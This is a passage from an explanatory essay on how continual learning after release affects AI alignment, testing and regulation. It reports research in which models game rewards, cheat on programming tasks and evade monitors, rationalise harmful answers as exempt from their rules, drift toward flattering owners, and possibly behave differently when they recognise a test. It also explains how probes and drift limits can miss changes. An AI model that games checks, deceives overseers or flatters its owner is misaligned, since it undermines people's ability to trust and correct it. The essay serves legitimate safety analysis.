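*Conditional misalignment* (2026) examines three remedies for the broad misalignment that can result from training a model on examples of bad behaviour. The first mixes harmless examples into the bad ones, and the second trains the model afterwards on examples of helpful, harmless and honest behaviour. The third, inoculation prompting, adds an instruction during training that asks for the bad behaviour, so that the model does not learn to behave that way by default. With each remedy, the model could look well aligned on standard questions, but the broad misalignment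 returned when the context resembled the bad training data.

The second remedy resembles the daily session of character training that the Aether essay proposes for agents that keep learning. Such a session might restore good answers to general questions while leaving bad habits in the owner's particular kind of work. The experiments began from narrow, deliberately bad training, so they do not show that this would happen with an ordinary owner. However, they do show that good answers to general questions after each session would be weak evidence that the session had worked.

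Filtering an owner's data also has limits. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers made a GPT-4.1 model misaligned by training it on insecure code. They then had it write sequences of numbers and threw out any that contained one of 34 numbers with unpleasant associations, such as 666. Training on the remaining sequences could still make another model misaligned, even though no reader would have found anything objectionable in them.

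This result is most relevant to systems that learn from other AI models' output, as Grok 4.5 did from records of coding agents. It gives some support to Alex Mallen's concern that dispositions could pass from one instance to later ones, and it shows that this could happen without a deliberate message. However, the first model in the experiment was misaligned by design, and all the number sequences came from it, so its influence was not diluted as it would be in a large pool of data.

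### What months of use would add

None of these experiments follows a real person's adapter over months. Most make a single change to a model, using a public dataset or synthetic examples, and test it after training ends. Betley and colleagues note that most of the data behind emergent misalignment has been at least partly synthetic. In one study that used incorrect answers written by people, broad misalignment appeared, but alongside incoherent output.

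Each mathematics run in *Unforgotten Safety* trained on a fixed public dataset, so it can't show what happens when an owner reacts to the changed model and those reactions become the next training data. If the agent grows more agreeable and the owner comes to expect agreement, each change could reinforce the other. The lack of this feedback is a bigger gap than the number of updates. With 5,000 examples, batches of five and three passes through the data, each run took about 3,000 steps. An agent like OpenClaw-RL, which updates after every 16 samples, would need well over two years to take that many if its owner produced 50 samples a day.

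Even the longer sequences studied so far are short by this standard. In *LifeAlign*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025) report knowing of only two earlier projects that taught a model one set of preferences after another. One split a single dataset in half, and the other used three datasets. Li and colleagues used a sequence of six and report that their method retained earlier preferences better than existing methods. After each task, it adds 20% of the new examples to a fixed-size replay store, removing the oldest examples when the store is full. For a personal agent, the oldest examples would probably be the developer's safety examples, so the developer would need to exempt them from removal.

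Evidence on honesty is thin. Kim and colleagues tested their fine-tuned models on TruthfulQA, which measures whether a model repeats common falsehoods. After training on Dolly, the Llama model scored 32.58 with ordinary fine-tuning and 49.35 with weight averaging. The training method evidently affects truthfulness as well as refusals, but being honest with an owner who would prefer a different answer takes more than getting facts right.

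The closest evidence on flattery comes from personalization through text. *Personalization Increases Affective Alignment but Has Role-Dependent Effects on Epistemic Independence* (2026) tested nine leading models on advice, moral judgement and debate, with and without information about the user in the context. Personal information generally made the models more deferential and more ready to validate the user's feelings. It also led them to challenge the user's assumptions more often when acting as advisers, but to give up their own position more often when acting as social companions and the user disagreed.

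An adapter made from a personal profile by context distillation would probably carry over some of both tendencies: firmer advice and weaker resistance in friendly conversation. An adapter trained on its owner's approval might not, since the reward could favour agreement both in advice and in friendly conversation. A single flattery score would be a poor test, because the two tendencies could cancel each other out.

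## How to test a model that keeps changing

Developers usually finish a model's safety training and testing just before they freeze its weights, so no later training can undo the result. *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* calls this a last-mover advantage and argues that safety work loses this advantage if a model keeps learning after release. Anything the model learns from its users comes after both the safety training and the tests.

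Tests before release therefore become a weaker guide to the copies people use. Automated tools such as Petri can test a frozen model in thousands of scenarios, but an agent with months of stored experience is harder to imitate. A tester can invent a memory of the right size, but making it realistic is harder because its events have to lead to one another over months. The developer could instead test copies at regular intervals during use, which would be expensive, or test the released model without any experience and hope that the results carry over. The essay is cautiously optimistic about the second option if updates are stored as text and sufficiently bounded.

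Learning after release also weakens data filtering, in which a developer removes dangerous material from the text used to build a model. An agent that keeps learning could pick up the missing material from a user. Companies that offer fine-tuning can scan a customer's whole dataset before training on it, but a malicious user could feed an agent the same dataset one item at a time, which would be much harder to spot. If the agent stores what it learns as text, a filter can at least check that text.

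### Testing paths instead of snapshots

Ideally, testers would examine a system after every update, but Pacchiardi and colleagues consider this infeasible when updates are frequent and differ between users. In the keynote *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, Stephanie Chan imagined every Fortune 500 company having its own model that updates every minute, which would produce 720,000 versions a day.

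Pacchiardi and colleagues propose testing how a system changes over time. They describe the system by its state z, which can include its weights, its stored notes and its current context. After each exchange, an update mechanism U produces a new state:

z ← U(z, x, y, r)

where x is the input, y the system's output and r the feedback. In a frozen system, z never changes. Because a state may contain billions of numbers that mean little by themselves, the researchers summarize it as a behavioural profile. This is a much shorter list of capabilities, such as planning, and propensities, such as honesty or a tendency to refuse. As the state changes, the profile traces a path, which they call a trajectory.

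The proposal has two goals. Landscape characterisation means finding which profiles a system can reach and how probable each one is under different kinds of use. It matters most for ordinary users, such as doctors whose assistant learns from empathetic conversations and gradually stops reasoning well about patients' privacy. Trajectory forecasting means predicting how one instance will change. It matters most against attackers, who might weaken a chemistry tutor's refusals with a long series of harmless-looking questions.

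To explore the landscape, testers would build a trajectory elicitation sandbox, where many copies of a system go through long simulated histories:

1. Testers give each copy a series of inputs. They can write these in advance, use simulated users who react to the copy's answers, or let the copy choose what to do next.
2. The copy receives feedback and updates itself as it would in real use.
3. At regular intervals, the sandbox switches learning off and tests the copy's capabilities and propensities.
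4. Learning resumes, and successive test results chart the copy's path.

The tests in step 3 have to cover behaviour with no obvious link to the training. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a case in which rewarding a "Nerdy" conversational style made a model mention goblins more often.

The recorded histories then become training data for a predictive monitor, a program that forecasts an instance's later profile from its current state and likely inputs. The monitor might estimate the chance that an agent's ability to write attack code will pass a set threshold within a month. It does not have to predict individual weights. It should also flag instances that have become hard to forecast. Forecasting far ahead is especially difficult because an agent's answers affect what its owner asks next. The researchers cite an existing statistical model that predicts how a language model's behaviour shifts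 as evidence builds up in its context, though the weights do not change in that example.

The results would depend on how realistic the simulated users are. Jackson and colleagues trained Cursor's Composer on real users partly because simulated ones introduce errors. In a sandbox, a small error in how simulated users react could affect every later exchange, causing the test copies to change in ways that real copies rarely do. An agent might also behave differently if it recognized the sandbox as a test.

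### Small differences and several end states

Pacchiardi and colleagues name two obstacles that could defeat their proposal, both known from the mathematics of systems that change over time. One is sensitivity to small differences. A monitor can only work if similar copies with similar experiences stay similar, but in a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny differences grow exponentially. If the gap between two copies doubled every ten updates, a gap of one millionth would grow to about 1 after 200 updates. Measuring the starting state a thousand times more precisely would extend useful forecasts by only about 100 updates.

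The other obstacle is that a system may have several attractors, or stable end states. In an invented example, x is the share of disagreements in which an agent gives way to its owner. Owners of an agreeable agent come to expect and reward agreement, while owners of a firm agent come to value firmness. As a result, x moves halfway toward 0.9 each month if it is above 0.5, and halfway toward 0.1 if it is below. After two months, an agent that starts at 0.45 has fallen to about 0.19, while one that starts at 0.55 has risen to about 0.81. If every copy in the sandbox started below 0.5, testers would see them all grow firmer and would have no evidence that other copies could grow more agreeable.

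Testers can demonstrate sensitivity with just two copies that start almost alike and then diverge, and a single unexpected end state shows that they missed an attractor. But they cannot rule out either problem, however many test histories go well. An attacker can also search for unusual inputs that testers did not try, and the resulting behaviour may persist after the attack ends.

*ContextEcho* (2026) offers some evidence of irregular change, although the drift it measured came from context, not weights. It tracked the assistant persona of 23 leading models through long programming sessions. Some models drifted substantially and others little, and a model's family did not predict how much it drifted. The drift did not accumulate slowly and uniformly, and condensing the conversation did not reliably remove it. A monitor designed for a steady rate of change would probably have forecast the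 drift poorly.

Pacchiardi and colleagues reply that only experiments can show how serious these obstacles are for a given system. They want testers to start with today's systems, which already learn from context and stored notes. Developers could then use the results to choose update mechanisms that are easier to test. They could also stop a system from accumulating experience past the point where forecasts are reliable, or add a circuit-breaker that pauses or reverses learning when a monitor can no longer track the system.

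Another option is a contractive update rule, which brings any two states closer together when they receive the same experience:

‖U(z) − U(z′)‖ ≤ c‖z − z′‖, with c below 1

If c is 0.9, any gap shrinks to at most 35% of its size after ten updates. Copies given the same experiences then can't diverge chaotically or settle in different end states. But the effect of a single lesson fades at the same rate, with at most about 0.5% left after 50 updates, so the system would be predictable partly because it forgets. Real owners also react differently to different copies, as in the example of the agreeable agent, so a contractive rule alone would not guarantee that their agents converge.

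### What 300 good adapters prove

Testers can also examine copies that are already in use. Suppose a provider with a million users picks 300 of their adapters at random, tests each one and finds no failures. If a share p of all the adapters would fail, the chance of picking 300 good ones is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

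The provider can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of the adapters fail. Among a million users, that still allows almost 10,000 failing copies, though this is an upper bound and the true number could be zero. When none of n tested adapters fail, the upper bound on the failure rate is roughly 3/n, so reducing it tenfold takes ten times as many tests.

| Adapters tested, none failing | 95% upper bound | Failing copies still possible among a million |
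|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 100 |

With the 330 harmful requests that Qi and colleagues used, testing 300 adapters means grading 99,000 answers. Testing 30,000 means grading 9.9 million.

These figures assume that the test detects every failing copy. If it detected only half of them, the bound for 300 adapters would double to about 2%, or 20,000 copies. The sample also has to come from real users, because finding no failures in 300 simulated histories limits only the failure rate among simulated histories, which may differ from the rate among real users. If the adapters update every night, the bound applies only to the versions that existed on the day of the test.

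Failures may also cluster in small groups of users. If 1,000 of the million users work with hazardous chemicals, a random sample of 300 has a 74% chance of including none of them. A provider should therefore take extra samples from groups whose work makes a failure more likely or more harmful, and calculate a separate bound for each group.

### What a limit on drift allows

A provider could instead measure the drift of every copy and withdraw any that exceeds a limit. It would use the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which Paula and colleagues used to track three small models. This measure compares two models' probabilities, so no one has to grade answers, which could make it affordable to use on every copy.

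Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, converts a limit on divergence into a limit on changes in behaviour. Let D be the divergence of the adapted copy from the base model, measured in nats (the unit that goes with natural logarithms). Let A be any type of output, such as answers that help someone write malware. If p(A) is the probability of such an output from the adapted copy and p₀(A) its probability from the base model, then

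|p(A) − p₀(A)| ≤ √(D/2)

For D = 0.02, the right-hand side is √0.01, or 0.10, so no behaviour can become more than 10 percentage points more likely. A limit of 0.02 would be very strict compared with the drifts of 3.27 to 8.02 that the three small models ended with. But 10 percentage points is still a large increase for a harm that the base model almost never causes.

For rare behaviour, the definition of the divergence gives a tighter limit than Pinsker's inequality. The table shows the highest probability a behaviour could reach with a divergence of 0.02 nats.

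| Probability in the base model | Highest probability in the copy | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| 45% | 55% | 1.2 times |
| 0.1% | 1.2% | 12 times |
| 0.0001% | 0.29% | 2,900 times |

A harm that occurred once in a million answers could therefore occur 2,900 times in a million without the copy exceeding the limit.

Averaging over prompts makes the limit weaker still. Suppose a copy matches the base model exactly on 99 prompts out of 100, but on the remaining prompt the chance of a harmful answer rises from 10% to 90%. If nothing else about its answers changes, the divergence on that prompt is

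0.9 ln(0.9/0.1) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.9) ≈ 1.76 nats

The average over all 100 prompts is below 0.018, so the copy passes. If the provider's prompts included no request of that kind, the measured drift would be zero.

Paula and colleagues compared predictions for only the next word fragment, but divergences add up over a whole answer. An average of 0.02 nats per fragment comes to 2 nats over 100 fragments. Pinsker's bound is then √1, or 1, which rules nothing out because two probabilities can never differ by more than 1. A useful drift limit would therefore cover whole answers and set separate maximums for prompts on dangerous subjects. Even then, the provider would need to test directly for the rarest harms.

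### Testing each release and going back

When all users share one model, a developer can test each new version before releasing it, as Cursor does with Composer. *A Six-Dimensional Taxonomy of Post-Training Adaptation Techniques with Applications in AI Governance* (2026) explains that these tests need to be broad because retraining that can change every weight can have side effects on any task. The developer should therefore run automated tests of the whole system against a frozen record of earlier behaviour, and keep the old checkpoint so it can return to the earlier weights. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026) adds that each round of training may weaken what the model learned in earlier rounds, so developers have to measure forgetting over the whole series of updates.

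Even good tests let some harmful updates through when updates are frequent. Suppose one candidate update in ten is harmful and the tests catch 95% of those. At Composer's maximum of about 1,750 checkpoints a year, about 175 would be harmful, and about nine of those would reach users.

Chan warns that a model may also adapt to tests that developers run repeatedly, especially if the results feed back into training. Its scores could then stay high while its behaviour elsewhere got worse. Keeping some tests out of training and regularly replacing others would reduce this risk. Some risk would remain, because a developer who selects updates by their scores favours those that happen to suit the tests.

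Rollback limits the damage from a fault that the tests missed if the developer has a checkpoint from before the fault began. Going back six weeks also erases six weeks of useful learning. For personal adapters, storage limits how many checkpoints a provider can keep. Saving an 8.4 MB adapter every day would take about 3.1 GB per user per year, or 3,100 TB for a million users, so a provider might keep daily copies for a month and monthly copies after that.

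Restoring an agent's earlier weights does not change its owner or its update rule. If the agent became dishonest because its owner rewarded flattering reports, the restored copy would probably learn to flatter again. When Composer learned to avoid bad scores, Cursor had to change the reward to stop the behaviour. A provider that rolls back a personal agent would also need to find out what caused the fault before turning learning back on.

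### Fixed parts and internal checks

Some proposals would keep part of the model stable while the rest learns. Chan draws on the philosopher W. V. Quine's picture of a person's beliefs as a web, in which experience easily changes the beliefs at the edge, but those near the centre, such as logic and fundamental values, are much harder to change. She asks whether replay or Elastic Weight Consolidation, which penalizes changes to important weights, could give a neural network a similar unchanging core. A tester could then examine the core once and focus later tests on the parts that change.

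Neural networks don't keep their skills in separate compartments. Chan cites research suggesting that a skill depends on a broad foundation and is hard to isolate. Behaviour can also change when the base weights stay fixed. LoRA leaves all of them unchanged, but training an adapter can still stop the model from refusing harmful requests. A stable core would therefore support an alignment claim only if it controlled the relevant behaviour however the other parts changed.

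A separate filter on the model's outputs comes closer to this, because the model's learning does not alter the filter. Pacchiardi and colleagues expect such filters to remain useful against clearly harmful outputs, but warn that a filter tuned to the model as released could miss new abilities and tendencies, or detect them too late.

Testers can also use activation probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal numbers as it works. According to Chan, probes perform about as well as classifiers built from language models, with a fraction of the computation. But a probe may go out of date if the model keeps learning. Suppose deception in the base model appears as the pair of internal numbers (1, 0), and the probe raises an alarm when the first number exceeds 0.8. If later training changes the pair for deception to (0.6, 0.8), the probe reads 0.6 and does not raise an alarm. A provider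 would have to check the probe against known examples of deception after each substantial update.

Chan also suggests metamorphic testing, which checks that an answer stays the same when an irrelevant detail of the request changes. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws the same way day and night, even after the laws have changed. The method suits systems that keep learning because the tester doesn't need a fixed list of correct answers. But a copy that helps with malware in both English and French would pass a test of consistency between languages. Chan noted that researchers had not yet applied probes or metamorphic tests to continual learning, and that the two methods would probably not be enough.

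### Repeating the character training

Developers could also repeat a model's character training to try to regain the advantage of training it last. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes such training as largely unexplored in public research as of mid-2026.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* compares its proposed daily session of character training to a procedure in "Jackson et al. (2026)", which appears to be the post by Jackson and colleagues on retraining Composer every few hours. The post describes retraining, testing and release, but no character training. It therefore supports the daily schedule but gives no evidence that the sessions would preserve a model's values.

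*It's Just a Small Weapon* (Khursheed, Morris and Roger, 2026) provides more direct evidence of what happens when later rewards conflict with a model's character. The researchers trained gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI, to follow a short constitution with rules that included avoiding harm, being honest and never gaming an evaluation. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for answering harmful requests rewritten as mathematics problems.

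Without character training, the share of harmful answers to such requests rose from 8% to 82% in 60 training steps. The character-trained models had reached 60% by then and caught up with the original model by step 120. Continuing to reward answers that followed the constitution on some of the other prompts slowed the change further, but the share still reached 65%. Character training without the rule against harm slowed the change about as much, so the delay did not come from that rule in particular.

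The character-trained models also showed more motivated reasoning. In 92% of their harmful answers, the reasoning included an argument that the rules did not apply, compared with 34% for the original model after the same reinforcement learning. One such argument was that a shiv was "just a small weapon". Putting the constitution back into the context did not bring harmful answers close to their earlier level. A tester who only asked such a copy about its principles could therefore get reassuring answers and miss the change in its behavior.

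In a second experiment, Khursheed and colleagues rewarded the models for cheating on programming tasks. The character-trained models still learned to cheat, and also rewarding them for following the constitution did not reduce the cheating. Monitors caught a smaller share of their cheating than of the original model's. Some of the character training survived, since these models cheated less than the original on text tasks unlike the ones in training. Both experiments rewarded behavior that directly opposed the constitution, which makes them harsher tests than most jobs would be.

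Repeated safety training looks more effective when the new material is harmless. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) tested models that had learned a persona from the start of training. After further training on 60,000 chemistry texts, the success rate of harmful requests rose from about 2% to between 20% and 60%, and learning the persona early gave no clear protection. Adding 3,000 of the original safety examples to the new training, or one for every 20 new texts, brought the rate back to about 2%. The same proportion worked for Alssum and colleagues. Learning the persona early did improve results on tests of the models' values, and this advantage remained after the chemistry training.

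Regular retraining is therefore promising against ordinary forgetting, but it may not work if an owner keeps rewarding misconduct. Mixing safety examples into every update also has an advantage over retraining once a day, because if refusals weaken during the day and recover overnight, people who use the agent in the evening get the version with the weakest refusals. A fair test of daily retraining would examine the copy just before each retraining session, when it has had the most time to change.

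### Correcting faults sooner

Freezing a model's weights also carries a safety risk, because any fault in them stays until the developer releases a new version. *Position* (2026) argues that no finite period of training can capture the complexity of the world a system will operate in, and that training a system and then freezing its weights only postpones the problem of continual learning.

*How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* lists faster correction as a possible benefit of continual learning. If an agent responds badly to a new kind of situation, its developer could retrain it promptly. The essay suggests that this may be more robust than the common fix of adding an instruction to the model's context. An agent that remembers its past actions could also explain them better, if it is honest.

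The benefit could be large. If a fault affects 1,000 conversations a day and the correction waits 90 days for the next release, the fault affects 90,000 conversations. With a five-hour update cycle, it affects about 200, or still only 2,000 if the developer spends two days testing the correction. Developers can also issue urgent updates to a frozen model, so the real difference may be smaller.

Fast correction works only if the agent learns the intended lesson without losing other good behaviour. According to the essay, a system that is good at learning new skills during use may not be equally good at learning better conduct. Teaching an agent to stop giving one kind of dangerous medical advice might also make it refuse ordinary questions about medicines, so corrections need the same broad tests as any other update.

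## When the law treats a changed model as a new one

Regulators have the same difficulty as testers, because a developer may change a system after they assess it. A law can require a new assessment once a change crosses a threshold. It can also let a regulator or assessor approve a range of changes in advance, together with the method of making them. The European Union's AI Act uses both approaches.

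### Substantial modification in the EU

The AI Act has separate rules for AI systems and AI models. A system is a whole product, such as a recruitment tool, and a model may be one of its components. The strictest rules for systems apply to those the Act classes as high-risk, including tools that rank job applicants and many medical devices. Providers must put these systems through a conformity assessment, which checks them against requirements such as accuracy, risk management and human oversight.

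A "substantial modification" makes a new assessment necessary. According to CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), a change is substantial if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first assessment, and it either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the purpose that the assessment covered. CERRE is a think tank whose corporate members include Apple and Microsoft. The law treats the changed system as a new one, even if the same customer keeps using it, according to myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*. Anyone other than the original provider who makes such a change becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties.

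The definition does not mention weights. CERRE gives the example of a retailer that uses a high-risk tool to screen job applications. If the retailer also starts using it to judge existing employees for promotion, and adds a feature that analyses video recordings, the change is probably substantial. Retraining the tool on the latest twelve months of applications is a harder case, because its accuracy may shift between demographic groups. Raising or lowering the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's settings involves no training, but it might change who gets an interview.

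This approach fits the earlier finding that text and weights can produce the same behaviour, since a change in either could require a new assessment. But it requires a first assessment to compare with. A general-purpose assistant that nobody has sold for a high-risk use normally has none, as CERRE points out, so months of learning from its owner would not count as a substantial modification.

These rules do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in 2026. According to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the rules will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. In June 2026, the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on what makes a modification substantial.

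### Learning that the provider planned

The Act makes an exception for high-risk systems that continue to learn after sale. Changes to such a system and its performance are not substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. *Recital 128*, an explanatory passage of the Act, adds that the conformity assessment must have covered these changes.

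The reference to performance suggests that a provider must document more than its training algorithm to rely on the exception. Suppose a recruitment tool learns every month from recruiters' decisions. Its provider documents the data and training method and states that selection rates for men and women will differ by less than three percentage points. If one month's training raised the difference to six points, the result would fall outside the plan, even though the software had followed the documented method exactly. CERRE likewise concludes that learning has to stay within the limits set in the risk assessment.

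Some designs for personal memory would fit this exception more easily than others. In LINEUP, every user's main weight change is an average of factors the developer fixed beforehand, so a provider could describe the full range of these changes and test many points within it. The provider of an agent like OpenClaw-RL could describe the update procedure just as precisely, but the agent's eventual behaviour depends on what its owner rewards.

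A provider has some choice about how much change the first assessment covers. A broad plan costs more to assess but avoids reassessments later. An assessor would have to guard against a plan so broad that it excludes hardly anything.

Even a well-designed plan can fail to cover effects outside the system it applies to. CERRE describes a hospital where one program estimates each patient's risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide how readily to raise an alarm afterwards. The provider retrains the first program on more recent patients, as the plan allows, and its accuracy improves. The alarm program now receives risk estimates distributed differently from those used to validate it, so it may perform worse even though nobody has changed it. An assistant that learns could affect other software in the same way.

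### One third of the original training compute

General-purpose models, such as those behind chatbots, have their own rules. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain when a changed model counts as new. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. It has been able to fine providers of these models since August 2026.

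Whether a changed model counts as new depends heavily on who changes it. When the original provider continues training a model, before or after release, the Commission regards the result as the same model. A developer could therefore update its own model every five hours for years without legally creating a new one, though it would have to keep the model's documentation current. If the model is in the most capable class, which the Act calls models with systemic risk, the provider must also assess and reduce its risks continuously, so it cannot rely on an old safety test just because the model is legally the same.

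A different company that modifies the model becomes the provider of a new one only if its work significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As an indicative test, the European Commission asks whether the modification used more than one third of the computation that went into training the original. Compute, as the field calls it, is the number of basic arithmetic operations. For many language models it is approximately

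C ≈ 6 × P × D

where P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Suppose a company trains a model with 70 billion parameters on one million tokens of a user's writing, roughly 750,000 English words. The training takes

6 × 70,000,000,000 × 1,000,000 = 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations

An adapter would need somewhat less, because the software doesn't have to work out changes to the frozen weights.

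If a company doesn't know how much compute the original training took and can't estimate it, the guidelines substitute a fixed figure. This is 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk, the level above which the Act presumes such risk, and 10²³ for other general-purpose models. The table compares one user's update with each possible threshold. The first row assumes the original developer trained the 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens.

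| Threshold for a new provider | Operations | Multiple of one user's update |
|---|---|---|
| One third of the original compute, if known | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 million |
| One third of 10²⁵ (systemic risk, compute unknown) | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 8 million |
| One third of 10²³ (other models, compute unknown) | 3.3 × 10²² | 79,000 |

A single user's adapter falls far below all three thresholds. The Commission allows a 30% error in compute estimates. For a modification at the middle threshold, that error equals the combined compute of more than two million users' updates.

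When a customer fine-tunes a model through a provider's online service, the European Commission considers control of the weights an important factor in deciding who modified the model. If an assistant's developer keeps every user's adapter on its own servers, the adapters are probably part of the developer's existing model. A person who trains an open model at home is a separate modifier but would not normally become a provider, because they only use the model and don't place it on the market.

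### What the number of operations leaves out

Compute measures the amount of training, not what the model learned. Training on a million tokens of ordinary contracts takes the same 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations as training on a million tokens of insecure code, but the insecure code is much more likely to cause misconduct on other subjects. The earlier experiments also showed that very small weight changes can have broad effects. Compute is even less informative for a hypernetwork such as Profile-to-PEFT, which produces a user's adapter in a single pass, with almost no training for that user. Conversely, a company could exceed the one-third threshold by training on more text of a familiar kind without changing the model's refusals.

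The European Commission calls compute an "imperfect proxy" for generality and capabilities, and chose it mainly because companies can estimate it easily. A new provider's duties include documenting the modification, complying with copyright law and publishing a summary of the new training data. Compute fits some of these duties better than others, since a modification that uses a lot of compute has usually used a lot of data. Compute is a much poorer indicator of whether a copy still refuses to help with malware.

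Because the one-third test is only indicative, the Commission could decide that a much smaller modification had significantly changed a model's systemic risk. Removing a very capable model's refusals might be such a case. A company planning such a change would have no numerical threshold to check it against, and a regulator might not hear of the change until it caused harm. The Commission expected few modifications to reach the one-third threshold in 2025 and described the threshold as mainly forward-looking.

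### Many small updates

Adding small updates together can give a different legal result from judging each one alone. The guidelines require the original provider of a model that starts below 10²⁵ operations to monitor its compute throughout the model's life and notify the Commission if the total reaches that level. The 70-billion-parameter model in the table began with 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. Training adapters for nine million users, at a million tokens each, would bring the total to just over 10²⁵ if the adapters all counted as parts of one model.

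The guidelines contain no similar rule for other companies. They compare the compute for "the modification" with the original compute, but don't specify whether a long series of updates is one modification or many. Suppose a company retrains another company's model as often as Cursor could retrain Composer, up to 1,750 times a year, and uses two billion tokens each time. If the original training used 15 trillion tokens, the threshold is five trillion. Each update would use 0.04% of that, so no single update would count, but together they would reach the threshold after 2,500 updates, or about 17 months.

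There is a good argument for adding up updates of this kind, because each builds on the last and the final weights contain the effects of them all. The argument is weaker for a million separate adapters, because no copy has learned from more than one user and a total would describe the company's activity rather than any model that a person uses.

Because it matters who makes the change, the law could treat the same updates to Composer differently depending on who made the base model. Composer 2 started from Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.5, so Cursor's updates to it were changes by another company. If Cursor's owner replaced Kimi with its own model and ran the same updates, they would be part of that model's normal development. Users would have as much reason to want new tests in either case.

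### Approving changes to medical devices in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has developed the second approach in more detail. Manufacturers of medical devices ordinarily need separate authorizations for significant changes. A predetermined change control plan instead lets them make changes that the agency approved along with the original device, as Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions* explains. The current guidance is the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025).

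Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, says the manufacturer should use the plan to describe the changes it intends to make to the AI software, explain how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assess their likely impact. Manufacturers can use these plans on all the main routes to the US market, including premarket approval, the route for the highest-risk devices. According to Mondaq's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, the guidance also explains which changes still need a new application.

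Suppose a hypothetical program looks for signs of stroke in brain scans, and its manufacturer wants to retrain it every three months on images from newer scanners. The plan could require a test on 1,000 scans that the program never trains on, 200 of them from stroke patients. The manufacturer could then release an update only if it found at least 184 of the 200 strokes and raised no more than 40 false alarms on the other 800 scans. An update that found 190 strokes but raised 60 false alarms would fail, and hospitals would keep the previous version. Teaching the program to find tumours would be outside the plan and need a new application.

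With such a plan, the manufacturer doesn't have to prove that every update the rule can produce is acceptable, because an update that fails the test never reaches a patient. The fixed limits also prevent a slow decline over many updates.

The method works well here because the program has one job and doctors can establish the right answer for each scan. A general assistant has no fixed list of tasks, so its developer could set limits on refusals and factual errors and still overlook a growing tendency to flatter.

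### New and modified versions in California and New York

California sets its threshold in words rather than numbers. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers developers of the most advanced models. Developers must publish a transparency report before deploying a new frontier model or "a substantially modified version" of an existing one, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) explains. This duty applies to all frontier developers, while some other duties apply only to those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to the law firm ZwillGen.

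Unlike a compute threshold, the phrase "substantially modified" could cover a small update with a large effect on behaviour, but it is harder to apply to a model that changes constantly. A developer producing 1,750 checkpoints a year would have to publish almost five reports a day if every checkpoint counted as substantially modified. If none counted because each differed too little from the last, the model could change greatly over a year without a new report. Comparing each checkpoint with the version in the latest report would avoid both problems.

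SB 53 mainly addresses catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons or an incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people. If a copy became dishonest with its owner, that could be a serious failure of an alignment claim but have little to do with the law's purpose.

California also has an older rule about training data. According to the official summary in the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), a developer must document that data publicly whenever it releases a generative AI system, or a substantial modification of one, to the public in the state. If a system learns from its users, the new data would include their conversations, and the developer would have to describe them without revealing what people wrote.

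The Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53* noted that New York was still considering its own frontier law when California's governor signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's RAISE Act is a separate statute, so a developer that decides an update is too small for a new report in California can't assume it has no new duties in New York.

### Thresholds and plans for personal memory

A threshold is easy to administer because most changes fall below it and need no review. It suits a shop that fine-tunes a model on its product catalogue better than it suits personal memory, where the harm may come from many changes that are each too small to notice. A company can also avoid review by splitting a large change into small ones, unless the rule measures the total difference from the last assessed version.

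With a plan, more of the work happens before release. For a personal assistant, the plan might name the training method, exclude certain kinds of data, limit drift and require tests of refusals and honesty. It would also have to state what happens to a copy that fails, such as a return to the base model. How much testing is practical depends on how the assistant learns. Testing a million copies after every nightly update would be impractical. If all the copies are built from a small set of factors, a regulator could reasonably accept thorough tests of that set before release and random checks afterwards. A provider that trains each adapter freely on its owner's reactions would have a much weaker case for the same treatment.

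## What an alignment claim can refer to when weights differ

A law can define which changes to a model need a new assessment, but someone who reads that an assistant is aligned still has to work out what the claim refers to. The developer may have tested one set of weights, delivered another and used monitoring software with both. The table lists the four main things the claim could refer to, where P is again the claimed property and W₀ is the tested set of weights.

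| What the claim refers to | The claim in full | Evidence that would establish it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact weights | A model running on W₀ has P in the kinds of situation that testers tried. | Tests of W₀, and a check that the user's copy runs on an identical file |
| Base model and its descendants | W₀ has P, and so does every copy that develops from it through ordinary use. | Tests of W₀ and of many descendants with different histories |
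| Update rule | Every copy that the rule can produce from W₀ and permitted experience has P. | A proof about all reachable copies, or tests of a representative range of them |
| Deployed system | The whole service, including monitoring and rollback, keeps failures of P below a stated rate and corrects them within a stated time. | Records of use, drills with deliberately faulty copies, and timed rollbacks |

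People already rely on all four. When a safety institute tests a frozen model and reports the results, its claim is about those exact weights. Companies that keep one product name through many updates invite the public to trust the base model's descendants, and the European Commission similarly counts a model as the same one after its original provider trains it further. The EU's exception for planned learning and the FDA's change control plans are the closest examples of judging an update rule. The EU's rules for high-risk AI apply to the deployed system.

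### Reordering a network

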